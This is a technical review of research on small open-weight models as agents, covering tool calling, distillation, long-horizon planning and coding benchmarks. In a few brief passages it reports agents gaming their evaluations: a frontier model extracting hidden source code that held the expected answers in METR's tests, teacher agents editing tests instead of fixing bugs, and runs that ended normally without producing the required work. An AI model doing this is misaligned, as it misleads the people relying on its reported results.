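In a two-call chain, the agent can settle the order of its calls before it starts. For example, it might look up a customer and then use the customer's ID to fetch an order. It doesn't know the ID at first, but it knows where the ID will go in the second call. In a branching task, the result of one call determines which call comes next. If the order is over a spending limit, the agent has to check for an approval; otherwise, it can submit the order. A model that has learned a common sequence of calls can complete the chain without understanding the result, but not the branching task.

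This explanation fits the finding by Zheng and colleagues that disturbed tool output is the worst bottleneck. But AgentFloor doesn't isolate the cause, because branching tasks also allow six steps instead of four, which gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. GPT-5's score also dropped, by 31 points, so the difficulty isn't unique to small models.

Model size is a poor predictor of reliable tool use. The 8B version of Ministral 3 scored 84% on both single calls and chains of calls, while the 14B version scored 24% and 28%. Karmakar and Chatterjee have no explanation for this difference. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24B parameters, scored 93% on single calls but 16% on chains, a drop they suspect comes from a mismatch between the model and the template that formats its tool calls.

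Turning off reasoning mode raised Qwen3-32B's score on chains by 12 points but lowered the 14B version's by 12 and the 8B version's by 9. From the trajectories, Karmakar and Chatterjee infer that the middle-sized models needed to work out the chain in writing, whereas the largest could produce it without doing so and used up its output on unnecessary reasoning. Anyone choosing a local model would do better to test the exact model and settings than to take the largest that fits.

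### Students that guess instead of searching

In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that small models search less than large ones, despite knowing fewer facts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on successful trajectories from Qwen3-32B, using questions that require several pieces of information from Wikipedia. On 500 test questions, the student scored 47.9% and the teacher 60.3%, based on word overlap with the correct answers. The student searched 1.89 times per question and the teacher 3.02 times.

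The untrained student had scored 42.3%, so the transferred gain was only 31%. Annotators examined 66 cases where the teacher was right and the student was wrong. They attributed 33 to made-up facts or distrust of the search results, 23 to poor or insufficient searching, and 13 to faulty reasoning, with some cases having more than one cause.

Copying a knowledgeable teacher can encourage this kind of guessing. If asked where the director of the film *The Great Silence* was born, a teacher that remembers the director, Sergio Corbucci, can skip the first search and look up only his birthplace. The answer is correct, so the trajectory passes the filter. Training on a few such examples makes the student more likely to name a director without searching, but doesn't give it the teacher's knowledge of thousands of other films. The 1.7B model already had this tendency before training. When asked about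 the same film, it wrongly named Sergio Leone without searching.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, the Always-Search Policy, changes the teacher's examples. They prompt the teacher to act as if it knows nothing and to look up every fact. They then filter out trajectories in which it answers from memory, such as those containing "I remember", and train the student on the rest.

| Model | Score on the 500 questions | Searches per question |
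|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 42.3% | 1.72 |
| Ordinary distillation | 47.9% | 1.89 |
| Always-Search Policy | 57.6% | 2.47 |
| Teacher | 60.3% | 3.02 |

The transferred gain rose to 85%. The policy also helped the student cope with failed searches. When Liu and colleagues replaced 10% of the search results with failures, the ordinary distilled student's score fell by 12.1 points, while the new student's fell by 2.3.

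Liu and colleagues tested letting the student skip searches when it was confident, using a small classifier that estimated from the model's internal activity whether it knew an answer. Answering just the 10% most confident queries from memory lowered the student's score by 15.0 points, but the teacher's by only 0.6. Larger agents often have the opposite problem. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) notes that current agents tend to call tools even when they could answer directly. For a 1.7B model, an unnecessary search seems a minor drawback, and always searching added only about 0.4 seconds per question.

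In this experiment, however, a 32B model read the retrieved documents and passed on a summary of one to three sentences, so the 1.7B student never had to find the relevant facts in a long page. A system that ran entirely on a small machine would need to find those facts itself. The policy also made no difference on BrowseComp-Plus, a much harder search test, where both versions of the student scored about 10% and the teacher 21%.

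Liu and colleagues argue that finding information, not reasoning, is the main bottleneck. When they gave the 1.7B model the evidence from 926 questions that the teacher had answered correctly, it got 74.7% right. They compare this with the earlier 47.9%, but that score comes from a different set of questions, which wasn't limited to those the teacher had answered correctly, so the improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The model also failed on a quarter of the questions despite having the evidence.

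### Training on branches

If small models fail when tasks branch, an obvious response is to train them on branching tasks. *Agentic Qwen* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with reinforcement learning, starting with simple tasks such as finding, booking and confirming a flight. After each round of training, a larger model added alternatives to these tasks. For example, the flight might be sold out, so the agent has to look for a train. Some simulated users also tried to mislead the agent. A customer with standard membership might claim the cash compensation reserved for gold members, so the agent has to check the membership level before it acts.

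Qwen3-235B wrote these tasks, simulated the users and tools, and judged which parts of each task the agent had completed. The training of the students, AgenticQwen-8B and AgenticQwen-30B-A3B, depended on the larger model throughout, but it isn't distillation in the narrow sense because they didn't copy its trajectories.

Lyu and colleagues tested the students on the three parts of τ²-bench and four sets of multi-turn tasks from BFCL. Qwen3-235B averaged 52.0% on the seven tests. The last column shows what share of each student's gap to that average the training closed.

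| Model | Before training | After training | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 23.8% | 47.4% | 84% |
| 30B-A3B | 36.2% | 50.2% | 89% |

The biggest improvement was in the telecoms part of τ²-bench, where the 8B model went from 7.9% to 53.5%, slightly above the larger model. Progress was weaker on BFCL tasks where the agent has to ask for missing information before calling a tool. The 8B model reached 33.5% on these, and the 30B model improved only from 28.0% to 29.0%.

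Even after training, both AgenticQwen models failed about half the tasks. Qwen3-235B, the larger model they nearly matched, also scores below the two largest versions of Gemma 4. On τ²-bench, the averages work out at 56% for Qwen3-235B and 51% and 52% for the AgenticQwen models. Ollama lists averages of 76.9% for the 31B version of Gemma 4, 68.2% for the 26B version, and 42.2% and 24.5% for the two smallest. The comparison is rough, both because the test conditions may have differed and because Lyu and colleagues ran their baseline models without reasoning.

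Lyu and colleagues say that long contexts and open-ended work remain weaknesses. Their student models can take in only about 40,000 tokens, which may be why they did worse than Qwen3-235B on tests that involve reading long web pages. Lyu and colleagues also warn that using Qwen models to create the tasks, simulate the world and grade the results may have introduced a bias towards that family. They didn't test their models on AgentFloor, so it's unclear whether their training would help with its branching tier.

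### Are format errors the harness's fault?

A model that chooses the right action but puts a bracket in the wrong place arguably has the ability to use tools, and better software could make its calls work. Wang and Sang (2026) give good evidence for this in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on BFCL with a widely documented setup, and it scored zero. The model was writing calls, but the harness didn't recognize their format and recorded none. When they changed only the template that presents tools to the model and the parser that extracts its calls, the score on single calls rose from 0% to 96%.

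On multi-turn tasks, the same repair raised the score only from 0% to 19%. After the repair, the agent ran tools in 98 of the 100 tasks but still failed most of them. A bad interface can therefore hide almost all of a model's ability to make single calls, but most of the difficulty of longer tasks remains after the interface is fixed.

In AgentFloor, an interface fault could well explain Mistral Small's collapse on two-call chains. It is a less likely explanation for Qwen3-14B's 16% score on branching, because the model scored 92% on single calls and 84% on chains with the same interface.

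A harness can also prevent format errors as the model writes by using constrained decoding, which blocks any next token that would break the required format. If an argument must be a number, the model can't begin it with a quotation mark. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested this with five models of 0.6B to 4B parameters on 14 tasks. All five produced valid output every time with the constraint, up from 79% to 93% of tasks for four of them. Content accuracy rose from 77% to 99% for a 1B Llama model and from 78% to 99% for a 3B model, so the constrained 1B model was more accurate than the unconstrained 3B model.

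But one task required two calls, a web search and then an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, and the constraint didn't change this because a single call was still valid. The 1B Llama model made both calls and got full marks, though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows the same limit on BFCL. Enforcing the format did not change the accuracy of two models whose calls were already valid. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points but accuracy by only 5.5.

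Constraints can even make decisions worse. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, required three Qwen3 models (0.6B to 4B) to answer with one of ten tool names or "None". All three got better at choosing a tool when one was appropriate, but in English the 0.6B model's rate of correctly declining to call a tool fell from 65% to 35.5%. The constraint turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals, but it mostly repaired the format, since 545 of those answers had been unreadable. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found a similar trade-off. A constraint raised one 7B model's accuracy in choosing tools from 49.5% to 78.1%, but on a test of declining to call tools, it cut a 3B model's reliability from 83.6% to 60.9%.

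The most worrying errors are those the harness can't detect. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on creating 200 calendar events. When the prompt simply asked for JSON, every reply was valid and 91.5% were correct. With the format enforced, every reply was still valid but only 48.0% were correct. All 104 failures with the format enforced involved a wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. This looks more like a bad interaction between this model and this format than a general loss of ability. In the wider experiment, one of the three small models became more accurate under the constraint.

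Ray advises letting the model work out its answer freely and enforcing the format only at the end. The harness can then correct the punctuation without changing the model's decision, but it can't supply a tool call the model omitted or determine that the meeting should last half an hour.

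## Can small models plan and carry out long tasks?

Small open-weight models still fail most tasks that need many dependent steps. These failures don't show that the models can't plan, because small error rates compound over a long task and models also make mistakes when carrying out a plan they are given. Changes to training or the harness can also change the outcome without changing the model's size.

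### Writing a plan and carrying it out

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. For an agent that books flights, the plan might be to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose by price and travel time. An agent could write this plan correctly and still misread a departure time, skip a flight, or forget the user's $400 limit. That limit is a persistent constraint, a condition that every later step must meet.

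Most agent tests score only the end result, so they don't measure planning and execution separately. For example, the 7B model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 made 1% progress on Dong and colleagues' planning tasks, but we can't tell from that score whether it planned badly or failed to follow its plans.

### How small errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing two steps is p × p, and its chance of completing n steps is

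success = p^n.

Setting this equal to a target success rate s and taking logarithms gives the number of steps the agent can manage at that rate:

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Reliability per step | Success over 50 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 98% | 36% | 34 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |

Halving the error rate per step from 2% to 1% roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage, so two models that score similarly on a test of single steps can perform very differently on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues argue from this that small improvements in accuracy can still be very valuable.

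Agents can also undo mistakes. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, a step causes lasting harm only with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and

success = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^n.

An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs 80% of its errors leaves errors in 1% of steps (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01). It completes 61% of 50-step tasks, the same as an agent that gets 99% of steps right and never repairs an error. Teaching a small model to recover from errors may therefore help as much as making it more accurate, although repairs take extra steps, which matters if the harness limits the number of steps.

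### Where the formula breaks down

Real steps aren't independent, partly because some tasks suit an agent better than others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs each of its software tasks several times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

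Average per-step reliability is misleading when reliability varies between tasks. Suppose an agent is 99% reliable per step on half its tasks and 95% reliable on the other half. If each task takes 50 steps, the agent completes about 34% of its tasks. Using the average of 97% for every task would predict only 22% (0.97^50).

The failure rate can also change during a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving the model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common words. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The named words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied all the knowledge, so the model could fail only in execution.

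The test covered Qwen3 models of 4B to 32B parameters and Gemma 3 models of 4B to 27B, which had to answer without reasoning in writing first. All but the two 4B models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

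Accuracy might have fallen because the growing context made the task harder, or because the models' own mistakes led to more mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the history with a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when the whole history was correct, which points to context length. It fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

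When the history was correct, larger models did better at turn 100, and models above 200B parameters were nearly perfect. But errors in the history still hurt the performance of these very large models, and among models that didn't reason first, the effect grew with size. This may be because larger models are better at continuing any pattern in the context, including a pattern of wrong answers.

Ordinary models still became less accurate after earlier wrong answers when they were prompted to reason step by step before each answer. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, were just as accurate at turn 100 even if every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because that training taught them to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns.

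Two simpler remedies had drawbacks. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped a lot, but it suits this task unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs. With this method, an agent would lose a spending limit that its user stated in the first message. Asking the models to check their earlier work helped Gemma 3 at first but used up its context sooner. It did almost nothing for the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

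Adding numbers differs greatly from real agent work, so Sinha and colleagues also searched annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for cases where agents kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, an online shopping test, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. These estimates rest on judgments about why an agent failed, not on controlled measurements.

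A follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), suggests that keeping track of progress is more fragile than doing the work of each step. In its experiments, inserting blocks of text into the context of Qwen3 models disrupted a counter far more than the processing within a step. The models wrote the counter down and read it back every time, so they weren't relying on an internal count.

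It is less clear whether failure rates also rise during realistic tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) used METR's repeated runs to test whether agents that get through the early part of a task become less likely to fail later. It found no evidence that they do, under an assumption about how short tasks relate to the beginning of long ones. A constant failure rate, as in the formula, is therefore still a reasonable first guess, and assuming a falling one would be optimistic.

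### AgentFloor's longest tasks

The sixth tier of AgentFloor, Karmakar and Chatterjee's tool-use test, combines planning and execution. Its five tasks require the agent to follow a set of constraints across 8 to 12 tool calls, within a limit of ten steps. GPT-5 passed 10% of its 49 runs, and gemma4:26b passed none.

The best small model was the 8B version of Ministral 3, which scored 16%. Its lead over GPT-5 is weak evidence that it is the better model, because the uncertainty intervals overlap widely (10% to 22% for Ministral, 2% to 18% for GPT-5) and Ministral's score may come from only four of the 25 prompts. Eleven of the 16 open-weight models, including Qwen3-32B, scored zero.

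GPT-5 and gemma4:26b failed in quite different ways:

| Outcome | GPT-5 | gemma4:26b |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 10% | 0% |
| Quit after at least two successful tool calls | 39% | 23% |
| Quit after at most one tool call | 24% | 0% |
| Completed only part of the task | 18% | 0% |
| Ran out of steps | 8% | 41% |
| Invented a tool | 0% | 36% |

GPT-5 mostly gave up early. Karmakar and Chatterjee acknowledge that this may reflect the prompt instead of a limit on ability. A general inability to execute many steps probably wasn't the cause, because in experiments by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 dictionary values in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Gemma4:26b kept going but used up its steps or called tools that didn't exist. The scoring checks for invented tools first, so some of the runs in the last row may also have run out of steps.

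Under AgentFloor's rule against invented tools, an agent also can't recover from calling one, even if an error message would have led it back to a real tool. In the formula, r is therefore zero for this mistake, although a deployed agent often gets a second chance.

Several changes to the prompt or settings helped one model and not the others. On a task about buying a bundle of goods, Ministral 3 8B made the right tool calls but then wrote its answer as text instead of calling the tool that submits a decision. Adding an instruction that it must call that tool raised its result from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. The same instruction had no effect on gemma4:26b, Qwen3-32B (without reasoning), GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini, because these models failed before they had an answer to submit.

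Doubling the step limit raised GPT-5's successes on the same task from 1 in 9 to 4 in 9. It didn't help on the other long tasks, where GPT-5 usually stopped well before the limit. Gemma4:26b ran out of steps more often, but Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect, though they didn't test it, that a higher limit would just give it more chances to invent tools.

They did test what might seem the most obvious remedy, telling the model to plan first, then execute, then submit. It lowered the overall AgentFloor score of all four models they tried:

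| Model | Change in overall score |
|---|---|
| gemma4:26b | −5 points |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | −6 points |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | −14 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | −33 points |

The prompt prohibited tool calls during the planning phase. Ministral followed this instruction and wrote a careful plan, but then gave a final answer in prose without reaching the execution phase. If AgentFloor's harness ends a run at the first reply without a tool call, as agent loops typically do, the prompt may have caused runs to end before the models could carry out their plans. The planning tool in Codex avoids this conflict because writing a plan is itself a tool call. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that small models do better without a plan, though it is a good reason to avoid this prompt.

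### How long a task can they finish?

The most widely used measure of task length is METR's 50% time horizon. METR records how long human experts take on a range of software tasks, fits a curve to an agent's success rate at each length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, not by the agent's running time or number of steps. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so adding up 2,176 numbers wouldn't count as a long task.

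GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

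These numbers are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction because of the choice of tasks (METR, 2026). METR also found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR has measured only a few open-weight models, mostly very large ones. It found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 performed about as well as frontier models from late 2024. In November 2025, it estimated Kimi K2 Thinking's time horizon at a little under an hour. That model has about a trillion parameters, far too many for a consumer graphics card.

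The update log on METR's time-horizon page also lists gpt-oss-120b and some Qwen models whose sizes it doesn't give. Up to May 2026, it listed no Gemma, Ministral or other model designed for a single consumer card. The small models in AgentFloor therefore have no METR horizon to compare with GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week.

Other benchmarks are a poor substitute for tests of long tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, compared frontier models with models that fit on one consumer graphics card, using users' ratings and general tests of knowledge and reasoning. The smaller models' lag was consistent with its earlier estimate of 5 to 22 months for open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

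If the same lag applied to long tasks, and the frontier's horizon doubled every 3.6 months, that horizon would be 2.6 to 69 times as long as a small model's. With a frontier horizon of one 40-hour work week, the small model's would be between 35 minutes and 15 hours. This range is too wide to be of much use, and nobody has shown that the lag applies to long tasks.

### Is size the problem?

These failures may occur because small models lack the capacity to plan, but context length, training data or the harness could also cause them.

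Long contexts are a problem for small models. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the smaller models lost accuracy on long histories even when every earlier answer was correct. But context length probably explains little of the results on AgentFloor's sixth tier, because those tasks last at most ten steps and use a small database, which should keep the history fairly short.

There is better evidence that training helps. Thinking mode removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 models without adding parameters, so their size doesn't make it inevitable. After training on a teacher's corrections, Li and colleagues' 4B student more than doubled its score on SWE-bench Verified, where tasks can take dozens of steps. But turning reasoning on or off in three Qwen3 models barely changed their scores on AgentFloor's longest tasks. Those scores were so close to zero, however, that the test could hardly have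 detected any harm.

Developers increasingly train small models specifically as agents. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) argues that many models for consumer hardware are general-purpose and lack the specialized training reliable agents need. It presents a model that was trained for multi-step planning, recovery from failures and long tasks, and that runs on consumer hardware with 4-bit weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces 3.7B and 7B models for local assistants and coding tools, and reports that both lead similarly sized models on SWE-bench Verified by wide margins. This result is consistent with the claim that agents need specialized training, but it doesn't show that the models plan better, because better coding alone could also raise the scores.

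The harness can matter just as much. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran four models of 0.75B to 4.7B parameters in five harnesses on an 8 GB graphics card. Each of the 18 tasks required the agent to leave certain files on disk. Of 357 usable runs, 127 left none of the required files, and the share that did so ranged from 6% in one harness to 69% in another. Of those 127 runs, 85 ended normally, with no sign of failure.

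The best harness was Mingbird, which Wang and Huang built themselves for small models. Its main feature is a set of checks that stop the agent from finishing until the work exists, but turning these checks off didn't clearly lower the score at any of the four model sizes. A simpler rule that blocks repeated actions mattered much more for the smallest model. Without it, the 0.75B model's score fell by 0.411 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 8 of the 18 tasks ended with no files. The rule may work partly by raising the recovery rate r, since it forces an agent stuck in a loop to try something else.

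Earlier studies described by Wang and Huang disagree about whether a better harness helps small models more than large ones. One found that the most capable model gained the most. Another found that more capable models gained less when repairing reported bugs but gained more when the work was more open-ended. Wang and Huang's own experiment has too few model sizes to settle the question, but it shows that a tiny model's score of zero can be due to the harness as much as to the model. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested only one harness, so their results may partly reflect it.

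Size seems to matter for execution. Within both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models kept a correct running total for longer. Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over several answers from a Gemma 3 12B model didn't make it as reliable as a larger model. The pattern is much weaker for longer tasks that also involve planning. An 8B model had the highest score on AgentFloor's sixth tier, while models of 24B, 26B and 32B scored zero. In earlier tests by Wang and Huang, a 4.7B model also beat a 35.5B one, though the larger model used only about 3 billion parameters for each token.

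None of these experiments measures how well a small model writes a plan. One test would be to give an 8B agent a correct, human-written plan and measure how much better it does on the same long tasks. A large improvement would suggest that planning is the main weakness, and a small one that execution is. Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan in every run, so they have no runs without one for comparison, and their task was much simpler.

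## How much coding ability passes to a small model?

Small models can learn a useful amount of software engineering from larger ones. In one large experiment, a student with 3 billion active parameters closed between a third and a half of the gap to its teachers on SWE-bench Verified, and about a third on a harder test. The gain depends heavily on what the student could already do. Newer small models from large developers score well above the students in published distillation experiments, so the remaining gap isn't a fixed limit imposed by model size.

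### One function or a whole repository

In older coding tests such as HumanEval, each problem requires one short function. The prompt contains everything the model needs, and the model writes the answer in a single response. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent starts with a bug report and an entire project. It has to find the faulty code before it can fix it, and the whole job can take dozens of turns.

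A model built for programming can still fail at nearly all such repairs. *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on SWE-bench Verified of 1.8% for the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder and 4.0% for the 14B version. Training on about 3,700 trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini raised these to 17.4% and 30.0%. That is very little data for teaching a model to program, so the students probably learned mostly how to apply coding skills they already had.

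Writing the right code is still the hardest part, at least for the teachers. Liang, Lyu and colleagues sorted the teachers' failed attempts by cause. In 75.7% of them, the fix failed at least one target test, although the agent usually seemed to have found the right part of the project. Only 8.7% failed because the agent had located just part of the relevant code, and 13.2% ended without a valid change. Most of the failed attempts reached the 40-step limit, so a higher limit might have let some of them succeed.

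### Why code is easier to distil than most skills

Software projects come with tests, which model developers can use both to create training tasks and to grade the teacher's attempts. Tasks such as planning a holiday have no comparable test. Liang, Lyu and colleagues took code changes that projects had already accepted and ran the same tests before and after each one. They kept a change if it made at least one failing test pass and no passing test fail. Only 2,308 of 102,582 candidates qualified, but the process took just 30 hours and nobody had to judge a fix by hand.

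Running the program also gives the agent feedback, such as an error message showing that a fix is wrong, while it can still change the fix. In the same study, 90.3% of successful trajectories included a script that reproduced the bug. The training data included attempts in which a test failed before the final repair, to show the student how the teacher recovered.

But Lauffer and colleagues found that a trajectory can pass every test and still be a poor example. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), which tested two teachers on an earlier collection of coding tasks called *SWE-Gym*, found that 7.6% to 9.3% of the passing trajectories had used up all 100 steps without finishing normally and had passed more or less by accident. Keeping only passing trajectories also left 65% to 70% of the tasks with no training example, because the teacher never solved them.

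The paper's remedy uses a human developer's fix for each task but never shows that fix to the student. A language model works backwards from the fix to list the facts an agent would have to discover first, such as which function receives the bad value. The software then builds a trajectory in short segments and keeps the shortest segment that uncovers enough of these facts in a sensible order.

This raised a 32B student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 39.6% to 50.4%. With the number of trajectories held equal, the score was 42.4%, so most of the improvement came from having examples for tasks that the ordinary filter loses. The score fell to 43.2% without the check that rejects edited steps that mention files or draw conclusions the agent has no evidence for yet. The student had apparently learned to make the same unsupported assumptions, much as the small search agents learned to guess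 from a teacher that already had the answers.

### Open-SWE-Traces

*OPEN-SWE-TRACES* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues at NVIDIA, June 2026) describes a much larger experiment, with 207,489 trajectories based on about 20,000 real code changes in nine programming languages. One teacher, MiniMax-M2.5, wrote out its reasoning, and the other, Qwen3.5-122B, did not. Both worked in two harnesses, OpenHands and SWE-agent, and took an average of 58 to 131 turns per task, depending on the teacher and harness.

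The researchers discarded attempts in which the agent ran out of steps, changed the tests instead of fixing the bug, repeatedly misused tools, or ran commands that could reveal the answer in the project's history. They did not require the fix to work. Only 65,244 attempts, or 31% of the total, solved the problem, although the paper gives the pass rate as about 40.6%.

The students were three versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The best one started from the Coder version, trained on all the trajectories and could work with or without written reasoning. Without it, this student scored 61.7% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 51.6% before distillation. Compared with Qwen3.5-122B, which scored 72.0%, that gives

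retention = 61.7 / 72.0 = 86%

transferred gain = (61.7 − 51.6) / (72.0 − 51.6) = 10.1 / 20.4 = 50%.

The table shows the same calculation for the other tests and for the stronger teacher. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 similar tasks in languages other than Python.

| Test | Teacher | Base | Student | Teacher's score | Retention | Transferred gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Qwen3.5-122B | 51.6% | 61.7% | 72.0% | 86% | 50% |
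| Verified | MiniMax-M2.5 | 51.6% | 61.7% | 80.2% | 77% | 35% |
| Multilingual | Qwen3.5-122B | 33.5% | 57.1% | 68.3% | 84% | 68% |
| Pro | Qwen3.5-122B | 28.4% | 36.8% | 53.6% | 69% | 33% |
| Pro | MiniMax-M2.5 | 28.4% | 36.8% | 55.4% | 66% | 31% |

The table omits MiniMax-M2.5's Multilingual score because the paper lists 80.2% for both Multilingual and Verified, which may be a copying error.

Retention is clearly lower on SWE-bench Pro, the harder test, than on Verified, mostly because the base model started further behind on it. Before training, the base model had 72% of Qwen3.5-122B's score on Verified and only 53% on Pro. Training raised retention by 14 points on Verified and 16 on Pro, so the lower retention on Pro does not show that difficult skills are lost in distillation.

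These ratios are less informative where the scores come from different harnesses. On Verified, the base model's 51.6% is a published result from OpenHands, the student's 61.7% comes from a modified SWE-agent, and the paper doesn't name the teachers' harnesses. The student's gain over the base model still looks reliable, because in a modified OpenHands the student scored 60.2% and the base model 50.0%. On Pro, Ahmad and colleagues measured the base model, the student and Qwen3.5-122B themselves, apparently all in the same harness, so the 69% retention and 33% transferred gain are probably the most reliable figures in the table.

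The Multilingual result is less certain. The student scored 57.1% in SWE-agent but 48.4% in OpenHands, and it isn't clear which harness produced the base score. If it was OpenHands, the transferred gain falls from 68% to 43%. Loops probably explain much of the difference between the harnesses. In OpenHands, the student got stuck in a loop until it ran out of turns in 5% to 10% of cases, even though the training data excluded trajectories that hit the turn limit.

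#### What the student learned from

The student's starting point had an even larger effect on transferred gain than the choice of test. Ahmad and colleagues also trained the general-purpose Instruct version and the Coder version on the same trajectories without written reasoning. In OpenHands, the Instruct model rose from 22.0% to 56.0% and the Coder model from 50.0% to 57.0%. Their final scores were almost equal, but their transferred gains against Qwen3.5-122B were 68% and 32%. The Coder model had evidently learned much of the same material already, so a low transferred gain doesn't necessarily mean the teaching was poor.

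Failed attempts also seemed to be useful training data. Training on all the trajectories gave 59.8% on Verified without reasoning, compared with 57.7% for training only on the successful ones. On Multilingual, the scores were 57.1% and 49.6%. An agent that ends with a bad fix may still have read the right files and reproduced the bug. However, the full set was about three times as large, so this comparison doesn't show that a failed trajectory is as useful as a successful one.

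Surprisingly, the student did worse when it reasoned in writing. It scored 59.3% with written reasoning and 61.7% without on Verified, 33.4% and 36.8% on Pro, and 47.6% and 57.1% on Multilingual. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that learning to reason takes more training than learning to act. Their experiment can't confirm this, because all the reasoning examples came from MiniMax-M2.5 and all the others from Qwen3.5-122B. The student is a Qwen model, so the Qwen teacher may have been easier for it to imitate.

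### Going down to 4 billion parameters

Much smaller students can also repair repositories, though far less often. In April 2026, *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues) collected results for Qwen3-4B on SWE-bench Verified. In an earlier project, SWE-Master, the model scored 27.6% after imitation and 33.4% after further reinforcement learning. It scored 38.9% with SWE-TRACE's own training pipeline.

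This pipeline differs from others mainly in the quality of its trajectories. At each step, the teacher proposes several kinds of action, such as inspecting a file, editing code or running a test. A checker that is given the bug's location picks the action that makes the most progress for the least text. A second pass then deletes unnecessary steps, such as reading the same file twice.

Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward designed for a weak student. Because GRPO learns nothing from a group of equal failures, Han and colleagues use a second model to score how sensibly the agent worked. With s as that score, from 0 to 1, the reward is

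R = (1 − γ)s if the fix fails, and

R = γ + (1 − γ)s if it passes,

where γ is a setting between 0.5 and 1. If γ is 0.7, a failed attempt can earn at most 0.3 and a successful one earns at least 0.7. An agent that finds the right function but writes a bad fix now does better than one that never finds it, and neither can outscore an agent that succeeds.

The same steps applied to Qwen3-30B-A3B show what the smaller size costs:

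| Stage of the pipeline | 4B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating ordinary successful trajectories | 33.6% | 56.4% |
| Imitating the shortened trajectories | 37.8% | 59.2% |
| Adding reinforcement learning, pass/fail reward | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Adding reinforcement learning, combined reward | 38.9% | 63.5% |
| Combined reward, plus guided search while running | 40.7% | 71.2% |

The 4B model stayed at roughly 60% of the larger model's score throughout. It got almost all of its ability from imitation. Reinforcement learning with the combined reward added only 1.1 points, and with a pass/fail reward the score fell by 1.6 points. These differences are fewer than ten problems out of 500, so they could be chance. Guided search also helped the 30B model far more than the 4B model. In guided search, the second model scores several possible actions before the agent takes one, but the search can only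 choose among actions that the agent proposes.

Han and colleagues present the 38.9% as a 5.5-point improvement over SWE-Master, but the two projects used different harnesses. Even with ordinary imitation alone, their model scored 33.6%, slightly above SWE-Master's result after reinforcement learning. They give no score for the untrained 4B model, so the gain from training can't be calculated. Li and colleagues found that an untrained 4B model solved 11.2% of the same benchmark in another harness, which suggests that training accounts for most of the final score.

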